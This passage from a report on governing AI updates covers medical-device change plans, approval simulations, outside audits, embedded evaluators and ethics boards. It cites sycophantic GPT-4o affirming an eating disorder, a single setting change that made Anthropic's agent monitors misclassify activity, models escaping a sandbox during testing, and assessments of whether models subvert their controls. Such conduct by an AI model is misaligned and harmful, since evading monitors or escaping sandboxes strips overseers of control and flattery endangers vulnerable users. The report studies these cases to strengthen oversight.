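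OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even small updates with their known limitations. The new tests should catch another sycophantic model. The promise about testers' impressions matters more, because the next bad update may have a fault that no test measures. But that promise relies on OpenAI to act against its own favourable results.

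### Change plans for medical devices

OpenAI could decide by itself that its update was ready, but makers of medical devices in the United States need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For years the FDA authorised only "locked" algorithms and reviewed significant updates separately. In 2019 it proposed letting makers describe future changes in advance, and Congress later wrote the idea into law. A maker can now submit a change plan, officially called a predetermined change control plan, with the device.

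The FDA explains the plan's three parts in its non-binding guide, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued in August 2025). Suppose a company sells software that assesses photographs of moles and wants to retrain it on pictures from more clinics.

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the company intends to make, here retraining on new pictures to improve accuracy.
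- The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect the pictures, retrain the software, test it and release the update. For each listed change, the FDA wants to see which steps of the protocol apply.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will limit the risks. For example, more pictures of pale skin might raise average accuracy but make the software worse on dark skin.

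Fibresolve, a product that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, has used such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the update. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for the share of patients with the disease that it detects and the share of patients without the disease that it clears. The developers also had to show that the new version was not appreciably worse than the previous one in subgroups of patients. They put each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets.

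According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a change that follows the plan needs no new submission if the device remains safe and effective. Other changes fall under the ordinary rules, which generally require a supplement to the original application for devices in the class with the strictest review. Minor changes that never needed a submission don't need a plan either. An FDA official quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, said authorised plans have included changes such as adding a compatible device or a human genetic variant.

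In February 2024 the same official said that plans would not typically suit changes to a device's approved uses (Al-Faruque, 2024, *FDA official discusses use cases, limits for device PCCPs*). The trade publication BioWorld reported that the final guidance, issued that December, relaxed this restriction.

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 43 of them (5.4%) had such a plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) adds that a test protocol was reported for 83% of those 43 devices and an impact assessment for 72%. Outsiders therefore can't always tell how a maker will check its updates.

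Another count, in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration in 2024*, found plans for 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. The two counts are hard to reconcile, because together they would imply only 15 plans among 626 devices in 2023 and 2025 combined. In both counts, most devices have no plan, and Dabek and colleagues say the reasons are still unknown.

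### "Substantial modification" in Europe

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the developer did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. A high-risk system that keeps learning does not need a new assessment if it changes only in ways that its developer specified in the original one.

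European law on medical devices has a similar test. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that the cost of a new assessment often leads makers to sell a model that never changes. The reform would introduce change plans like the American ones. Such plans would help only with changes that a maker can foresee when applying, and makers of novel devices often can't foresee much.

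Both legal systems work best when updates arrive as distinct versions. But an AI agent may change gradually as it accumulates memories and adjusts to feedback, so that nobody can say on which day the modification happened. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. To sell a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts, a developer would at least need to record what changed and when.

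### How repeated approval fails

When each update is approved separately, the chance of approving at least one worse version can grow with the number of updates. Suppose a test wrongly passes a worse version 5% of the time. If a developer submits twenty worse versions and the results are independent, the chance that the test rejects them all is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

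The simplest correction is to divide the permitted error among the tests. If each of the twenty tests has an error rate of 0.25%, the chance of any wrong approval falls to about 5%. But a stricter test rejects more good updates, so by a standard calculation it needs about 2.2 times as much data to keep an 80% chance of approving a given improvement.

The other failure can happen even when every test gives the right answer. Regulators often allow an update to lose a little accuracy, since it may bring other benefits and no test can show that two versions are exactly equal. If each update may be one percentage point less accurate than the last, a device that began at 90% accuracy could fall to 80% after ten updates without breaking the rule. Drug researchers call this bio-creep, which can occur when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the one before.

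### Simulations of bio-creep

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated different rules for approving updates to a diagnostic program. They measured the program's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if it improved at least one of these and lowered neither by more than five percentage points.

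In one simulation, each proposed update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating which measure got worse. Each update was acceptable on its own, but every two consecutive updates made both measures 1.25 points worse. A company could propose such updates in good faith, for example while making its software simpler or cheaper. Under a rule that compared each proposal only with the latest approved version, sensitivity fell from about 79% to 72% after roughly nine updates.

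The corrected procedure compares a proposal with each approved version in turn, starting with the oldest, and stops at the first comparison the proposal fails. This prevents a series of small losses from adding up. An error budget limits the expected number of bad approvals in any period of a chosen length. Each proposal uses part of the budget, and that part becomes available again once the proposal's tests are far enough in the past. In a variant, the developer also gets more budget by proving that a new version is better than the last benchmark.

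The table gives the program's sensitivity under five rules. In the middle column, the proposals improved at first and then alternated between getting worse and better. In the last column, the developer retrained the program on a growing set of patient data.

| Approval rule | Slowly worsening proposals, at the end | Mixed proposals, at the end | Growing data, average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
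| Never update | 79% | 70% | 57% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71% | 92% |
| Compare with the first version | 78% | 75% | 85% |
| Compare with the latest version | 72% | 80% | 84% |
| Compare with all approved versions, within an error budget | 78% | 80% | 83% |

The corrected procedure avoided bio-creep and did well on the mixed proposals. With growing data, it approved good updates more slowly than a rule that accepted everything, so its sensitivity was an average of ten points lower over the run, though this loss was far smaller than the loss from never updating.

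The procedure assumes that patients stay broadly the same. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking of versions change over time, the procedure's average sensitivity was 69%, compared with 71% for never updating, because bad updates looked good at certain moments. They say that neither version of their procedure can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest having experts review the whole system every couple of years and approving updates automatically in between.

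Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, tried to allow for patient populations that change over time. The method tries many approval rules, from cautious to permissive, and gives more weight to those that have worked well. It can also abstain and leave the case to a doctor, for a fixed penalty. If that penalty is 0.2 and the penalty for a wrong prediction is 1, the expected average penalty across all periods is at most slightly above 0.2. This holds only if the patient population changes by a limited amount from one period to the next and somebody supplies correct diagnoses for a random sample of patients in each period. As with the adaptive conformal method described earlier, the guarantee covers only the average, so results in a particular month can still be bad.

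All these procedures protect only the qualities they measure. Even if OpenAI had applied the corrected procedure to its existing test scores, it would have had no score for sycophancy.

### Whether freezing is safer

If a system is frozen, testers can examine one version for as long as they like, and their results continue to describe it. Users also can't corrupt its weights, as they corrupted Tay. But Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, argue that fixed systems are "not a viably safer alternative", because the world around them changes. Either the systems get worse or people have to retrain them, and both bring risks.

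The researchers illustrate this with a simulated pendulum. A program learns to swing a rod upright and keep it there while the joint slowly rusts. One copy keeps learning for 250,000 steps. The other is frozen, and the researchers replace it with the learner's current version every 30,000 steps. Without rust, the frozen copy eventually does as well as the learner. With rust, it no longer pushes hard enough and its performance falls, while the learner adapts. The researchers saw the same trend across 30 runs. The replacements were too infrequent for this rate of rusting, but more frequent ones might have narrowed the gap.

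Behdin and colleagues also cite commercial systems. Cursor Tab, a program that suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions people accept. Its developers release a new version every one and a half to two hours. This method led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. At the ride company Lyft, a system that kept learning how to match drivers with passengers increased revenue by over $30 million a year. Before the full release, Lyft tested the system by repeatedly switching between the old and new methods and comparing the results.

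These gains are real, but they are gains in usefulness rather than safety. At Cursor's pace, twenty updates take less than two days. The company receives about 33 million requests in two hours. That is enough to detect a fall in the acceptance rate, but perhaps not to detect a security hole that the programmer who accepted it won't discover until the following year.

Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to systems that receive a trustworthy measure of success during use. GPT-4o had abundant feedback, but that feedback was a poor measure of what was good for users. For a medical device, the right answer may not be known until long after the device gives its result. One company was developing a blood test for cancer that it would check against diagnoses made up to 30 months later.

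A system's behaviour can also change while its weights are frozen. Goemans and colleagues point out that new tools or scaffolds can give an unchanged model new abilities. For example, Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and found a previously unknown security flaw in real software.

A system needs some way to change when the world does, which is the strongest argument against freezing it. A developer can meet this need without continual learning by freezing and testing each version, using drift detectors to decide when to replace it, and then testing the next. This seems safer where errors are serious and feedback is slow. Continual learning makes more sense for code suggestions or ride matching, where feedback is fast and most mistakes do little harm.

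### Staged release and rollback

No test catches every bad update, so developers also limit how many people each update reaches. In a staged release, a small share of users gets the new version first, and the developer expands the release only if nothing goes wrong. In a rollback, the developer restores an earlier version.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to an OpenAI statement copied on Longterm Wiki. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week. A full release would harm 5,000 people in the first week, while a release to 1% of users would harm 50. Even if an update harms no one in that first stage of 5 million users, the 3/n bound still allows up to 300 harmed users a week after full release.

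The stages must also last long enough for problems to appear. OpenAI completed its April release in two days, and the problem became clear two days after that, when everyone already had the update. Its earlier A/B test was a kind of first stage, but the company wasn't watching for this problem.

Rollback requires a saved earlier version that still works with the rest of the service, which is harder to provide when a system keeps learning. Behdin and colleagues recommend keeping a fallback ready, but they also advise developers to treat a model as evolving rather than as a series of numbered versions. Unless engineers save copies regularly, they may not have a version from before a fault. An old version may also perform badly if the world has changed since it was saved. And a developer who has published a model's weights can't withdraw the copies that other people have downloaded.

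Neither measure can undo harm that has already happened. While the sycophantic GPT-4o was in use, someone testing the model by pretending to have an eating disorder asked it for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. It replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg. Restoring the old version would not have helped a real patient who had already acted on such a reply. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, notes that some physical injuries are irreversible too.

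Slow harms can also go unnoticed until after a staged release is complete. If an update makes a cancer test miss more tumours, a month's trial on 1% of patients will probably look normal, because the missed cancers may not appear until a year or two later. Before release, the developer can run the new version on stored samples from patients whose later diagnoses are known. This avoids the wait, but only for patients and equipment similar to those the samples came from.

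## Outside evaluators and auditors

OpenAI built the flattering version of GPT-4o, chose the tests for it and weighed the results itself before releasing it. An outside evaluator is an organisation, not owned by the developer, that tests a system or checks the developer's safety claims and practices. Outside evaluators have less reason to overlook bad results, but the developer usually decides what they can see, which limits what they can check.

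### What outsiders can check at each depth of access

Anyone can test a public product by sending it prompts and counting failures, with little cooperation from the company. But an outsider often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter, and the company may replace the model the next day. Some developers therefore give evaluators private access to several versions of a model and let them switch the filters off. The evaluators can then see what the model would do if an attacker got past the filters.

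Access to a model's internals lets evaluators use methods like the probes and importance sampling described earlier. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that evaluators should find out why a system behaves as it does, as well as observe its behavior.

Evaluators cannot tell from the finished model what its training rewarded. To find out, they need the training data, the rewards and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. An evaluator who had read OpenAI's records in April 2025 would have found the new reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings, and might have asked for a test of flattery. Developers guard such records closely. Apollo Research suggests that an independent party could review them and report only its conclusion. The public would then have to trust the evaluator, since nobody else could check the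 evidence.

Internal records and conversations with staff show how a company uses and controls its own models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first outside assessment of this kind. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had one employee spend three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting caused the software to misclassify the agents' activity, which made the monitors much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and prompting the public product would not have revealed it.

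### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor's finding of "no serious problems" means little unless readers know how much the auditor could examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Auditors take less on trust at each higher level.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can see | What they take on trust | Rough cost |
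|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, some internal documents, a few key staff | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Some model internals, samples of training logs, decision records, staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
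| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, and internal messages about safety and security | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, computer hardware and sites, at short notice | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks or break the cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

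After three weeks of testing, auditors in an AAL-1 audit might report that they found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They would probably catch a dangerous ability that standard tests bring out, but not one that takes more sophisticated elicitation. In an AAL-2 audit, they also rerun some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. These checks can expose carelessness or selective reporting of favourable results, but a company could still deliberately hide a training run.

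Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 to be at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

The main obstacle for auditors at these levels is making sure that the company has left out nothing important. An employee can switch off a safety feature in a moment, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. One proposed check, compute accounting, compares a company's records of its computing with what its chips could have done. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and its records explain 95% of their use over 90 days. The unexplained 5% comes to 450,000 chip-days, so those chips could have done a secret training run that needs 10,000 chip-days, but not one that needs a million. Auditors can rely on this calculation only if they know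 about all the company's chips.

Secrecy is another obstacle, because the information auditors need is often what a competitor or spy would want. Cryptography can in principle prove a statement about a model without revealing the model, but current methods need too much computing to be practical at scale. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried using secure hardware to protect both the model and the test, but only on small models outside commercial use. Auditors would also need continuous monitoring, because a company can invalidate their findings with one small change.

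Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that carry out such audits, so they have an interest in demand for them. They acknowledge, however, that today's audits are unlikely to detect deliberate deception.

### Risks that arise before release

Until recently, developers often showed outsiders only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Companies often use a model internally long before they release it, and a misaligned model could use that time to run without authorisation or to corrupt its successor. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, including how fully the company's monitors cover its internal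 use. Apollo's remaining reason is evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from their sandbox (a closed test environment) during internal testing. An evaluator who tested only the final version would have started after the damage was done. This is a good argument for earlier access, although it does not prove that an outsider would have found the flaw in time. METR's discovery at Anthropic makes it more plausible that one would have. Evaluators still need to test the final version, because people will use that version and late training can change how it behaves.

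METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In a letter published on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the investigators' access to information (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026).

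### The pledges of September 2026

That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September. Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed general support.

A pledge of "employee-like access" leaves much undecided, since some employees can see far more than others. On 18 September a group of evaluation organisations published AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. It set five conditions:

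- Evaluators must be independent and control what they write. A developer may not own them, have other significant business with them or make any payment depend on their findings.
- Each developer should host several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and let them disagree in public.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The developer may remove only certain sensitive information, within a time limit.
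- Developers must not retaliate against evaluators for unwelcome findings, and evaluators need funding that will survive such findings.
- Evaluators should have the same relevant access as senior employees who assess similar risks, including private conversations with staff.

OpenAI published its own principles four days later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* that, under these principles, assessors should be able to challenge the company's assumptions and reach their own conclusions. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. A delay is reasonable for a security hole, because publishing it at once would help attackers, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a company's safety claim is false.

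### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table combines details from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the announcements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

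| Assessor | Task | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models | Monitor and debug training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |
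| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory | Review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks; no payment; no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

These terms give outsiders much more access than a public product does. METR can examine checkpoints and monitoring records from training, and Transluce can read models' raw reasoning notes. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused and give its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

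But critics said the terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. These rules give employees little reason to report a problem that management would rather not discuss.

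OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Under the redaction rules, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions or refused confirmations limit its conclusions.

The critics are right about the pledge. Transluce says that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. The terms also do not meet some of the Forum's conditions, although Transluce's chief executive had signed the letter two months earlier. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact any "non-public information", which is much broader than the exceptions in the letter. The ban on publishing results about internal models also covers the models that Apollo's argument is about. Goodfire is less clearly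 independent than the others. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

Mowshowitz nevertheless welcomes the pilots, because the assessors are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily. This seems fair, particularly as Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. Voluntary programmes also have a weakness that better terms cannot remove. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers who invite scrutiny take on legal and reputational risks that less cooperative competitors avoid.

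### The White House accord

Also in September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a separate accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no dates. The dates were set on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance.

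The accord is voluntary and sets no deadline for auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, since the auditors will start up to a month before the company must have standards for them to check.

Hiring six good auditors at once may be difficult too. In January, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised organisations worldwide had only a few hundred people working full-time on safety evaluations of the most capable models, including about 15 to 20 at Apollo. Apollo's pilot with OpenAI alone takes six people. Large accounting and security firms have more staff, but most have much less experience with questions such as whether a model is hiding an ability.

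Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois requires large developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with the state's rules on safety frameworks. Because this is a legal duty, a company can't withdraw when it becomes inconvenient, as it could from a voluntary accord.

### From access to evidence, and from evidence to action

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make evaluation results useful now that companies have promised access. An outside evaluator working at OpenAI with a million transcripts has access, but has no evidence about deception until a test can tell deceptive transcripts from honest ones. The misses and false alarms described earlier limit that test no matter who runs it. The evaluator also needs to know how the transcripts were chosen. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood had to ask how the company had assembled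 the data they were analysing, and then requested a more complete set.

Evaluators can turn access into evidence by starting from a specific claim, as Apollo's pilot does with statements such as "models have not attempted subversion during internal use". One clear counterexample would refute this claim, but a search that finds none supports it only to the extent that the search would have detected such attempts. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends designing assessments around claims of this kind. It also warns that the whole effort may achieve little if evaluators' findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

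The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* provides some evidence on that last point. The researchers collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, and 179 of the 211 met their criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no public response in which the company named a specific fix, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and attributed it to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings in some way, but only one case led to binding action.

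Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of serious findings that the study counted as having no response. The study would count a problem fixed quietly, or before the evaluator published, as no response if the company did not credit the evaluator. But outsiders can't distinguish a quiet fix from no fix. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish which recommendations they will adopt, with a plan, and report on their progress. Evaluators could then test each fix, which would be more useful than the company's statement that it had made one.

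### Who pays the auditor

Companies that choose and pay their own auditors can reward a favourable report with more work. AI developers can also reward an evaluator with continued access to future models, which it may need even if it takes no money. Brundage and colleagues say developers now fund part of the field and philanthropy the rest, and they cite the "rubber stamping" in finance before the 2008 crisis.

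The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires highly polluting factories to have an outside audit every year, and the factories normally choose and pay the auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories, which they described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, published in 2013. They randomly chose 233 of the factories for a new system with four changes:

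- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work.
- Another team repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how accurate those repeat measurements showed the report to be.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust) in chimney smoke. According to the repeat measurements, the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not. The factories also reduced pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

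This is strong evidence that how an audit is organised can change both what auditors report and how factories behave. It does not show that central payment would be enough by itself, because the experiment also introduced random assignment, fixed fees and repeat measurements at the same time. The repeat measurements may well have mattered most, since they made it risky for auditors to report a false reading.

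AI auditors rarely have anything as simple to measure as dust in a chimney, and two honest teams can get different results on the same model if one is better at elicitation. But a second team could rerun a random sample of the first team's tests with the same prompts and settings, which would reveal invented or selectively reported results. An industry levy or insurers could pay for the work. Brundage and colleagues see advantages in payment by insurers or regulators but do not yet recommend a particular arrangement, because evidence on the alternatives is limited. Transluce's pilot is unpaid, but OpenAI still approves the staff and decides on further access.

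### New York City's bias audits

A New York City law requires audits of some automated tools that employers use to choose whom to hire or promote, but it leaves much to the companies' discretion. Since July 2023, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

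The audit mainly calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. If the tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 40/50, or 0.8. The law requires the employer to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so a tool with a ratio of 0.3 can still have a valid audit. The law also doesn't require anyone to check whether the tool selects people who are good at the job.

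In *Null Compliance*, published in 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as job applicants would. They found 18 published audits (about 5%) and 13 notices about the use of a tool. The other employers were not necessarily breaking New York City's Local Law 144, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Each employer decides whether its own tool does, and an employer with an embarrassing audit has a reason to decide that the law does not apply.

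New York State's comptroller, who audits public agencies, reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it reviewed, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

These studies show that a legal requirement can produce very few visible audits when companies decide whether it covers them and nobody checks that decision. The studies measured publication and enforcement, so they do not show whether the audits made hiring fairer. The White House accord makes clear whom it covers by naming six companies, but it lacks even an annual deadline like the city's.

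### What an audit can certify

An audit can certify that particular people examined a particular version of a system during a stated period and found that it did or did not meet a stated standard. The standard matters as much as the auditors' skill, because auditors who check a company against its own safety policy can certify only that it followed that policy, which may be weak.

An audit's result can go out of date quickly. An audit of GPT-4o that ended on 23 April 2025 would have described a version that OpenAI replaced for all users by 25 April. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate should list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and lapse automatically when one of them changes materially. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material. For things that change more slowly, such as how a company makes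 decisions, they suggest a full audit once or twice a year.

Readers also need to know whose information the auditors used. At present, auditors can usually say only "the company told us that it has no more capable model in internal use", which is much weaker than "we accounted for all its computing and found no such model". *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that every evaluation produce a public statement of the evaluation's boundaries, overall result and limitations, while the company and an oversight body receive the full report. For an AAL-1 audit, the public statement might read: "From 1 to 21 March we tested the version the company supplied, with its filters on and off. We found no ability to carry out the listed attacks. We did not examine other models, and we relied on the company's account of its training."

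## Ethics boards and other review committees

An auditor can describe what a system did in a test, but someone still has to decide whether the project should go ahead. Universities and companies often put this question to a review committee, which reads a proposal and judges it against a standard. What the committee can achieve depends on what people must submit to it, who sits on it, what standard it applies, whether it can veto a project, and who can dismiss its members.

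### Research ethics boards

The best-established committees review research on human beings and are called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States. Congress required them for federally funded health research in 1974, after newspapers revealed that government doctors had watched some 400 Black men in Alabama live with untreated syphilis for up to 40 years.

Under the federal regulations known as the Common Rule, a researcher sends the board the study plan and consent form before starting. The board has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. It may approve a study only if, among other things, the risks to participants are reasonable compared with the expected benefits. It can require changes, reject the study or stop it later. The university appoints the members, but its management cannot approve a study the board has rejected.

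Much AI work never reaches such a board. The Common Rule covers research that aims to produce generalizable knowledge and uses living people or their identifiable private data, and it mostly applies to institutions that take federal money. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether other people's moods affected what those users wrote. Cornell University researchers worked on the study, but Cornell's board decided that the work was outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

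Software that a hospital buys to manage its work can also go unreviewed. Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed* gives the example of a widely used program that picked out patients with complex health needs and underestimated the needs of Black patients. Hospitals used it for case management, which does not count as research, so no board had to review it.

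Even when a board does review an AI project, the Common Rule bars it from counting the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from a study among the study's risks, though those effects may matter most. If volunteers record their voices for a voice-copying program, for example, the board can check that they understood the consent form, but it can't consider whether criminals will use the finished program to impersonate people.

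### Whether these boards protect anyone

After half a century, there is still little evidence on whether ethics boards protect research participants. Abbott and Grady reviewed 43 studies of American boards in 2011. Most of the studies measured how boards worked, how long they took and how much they disagreed, and did not establish whether they made participants safer. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, recommended that officials look for ways to measure the boards' effectiveness.

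Boards can disagree widely. In 2006 Lee Green and colleagues reported that they had sent one low-risk observational study to the boards of 43 veterans' clinics. One board exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 gave it a full review and one rejected it as too risky. At least some of these boards must have misjudged the study.

The GAO tested boards more directly in 2009. Its investigators invented a medical device, a gel for surgeons to pour into a patient's abdomen after an operation, and sent a plan for testing it to three commercial boards. Two rejected the plan, and the third approved it unanimously, although the company and researchers named in it did not exist. Applicants pay commercial boards and can choose among them, so these boards have the same conflict of interest as the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

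None of this proves that the boards are useless. Nearly all medical research goes through them, so there is no unreviewed group for comparison, and they may deter the worst proposals before anyone writes them. But anyone who copies the model for AI would be relying on a protective effect that is mostly assumed.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University designed a second review to cover the effects on society that an IRB must ignore. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues describe its first year in *ESR* (2021). Researchers seeking a grant from the university's institute for human-centred AI had to write a short statement of how their project might harm society and what they would do about it. A panel from several departments read the statements and discussed the harder cases with the applicants. The institute released no money until the review was complete.

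Funding bodies often ask about the wider effects of a project, but *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that applicants have little incentive to mention harmful ones, because the criteria focus on public benefit. At Stanford, the institute chose proposals on merit before the panel saw them, so an applicant who admitted to a risk was not at a disadvantage to a rival who disclosed none.

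The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year, 35 of them for small grants. It sent ten of the 35 (29%) back for further discussion and eventually supported them all. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, research plans that left out affected people, misuse of the results, and data that represented some groups poorly. In a survey, 58% of the researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all of them were willing to go through it again.

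These results are encouraging for a cheap procedure, but they rely on researchers' own reports. Nobody compared the projects with similar ones that had no review, or followed them to see whether they did less harm. The review's main strength is probably its timing. A researcher can easily add a partner organisation or change a dataset before the work begins, whereas conference reviewers see only the finished paper. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, introduced ethics guidelines in 2021 and rejected one paper on ethical grounds that year, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026). It accepted several others on condition that the researchers made changes.

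### Google's council and Axon's board

Companies can give their own committees as much or as little power as they like.

| Body | Formal power | Who controls its membership |
|---|---|---|
| Google's advisory council (2019) | Advice only | Google |
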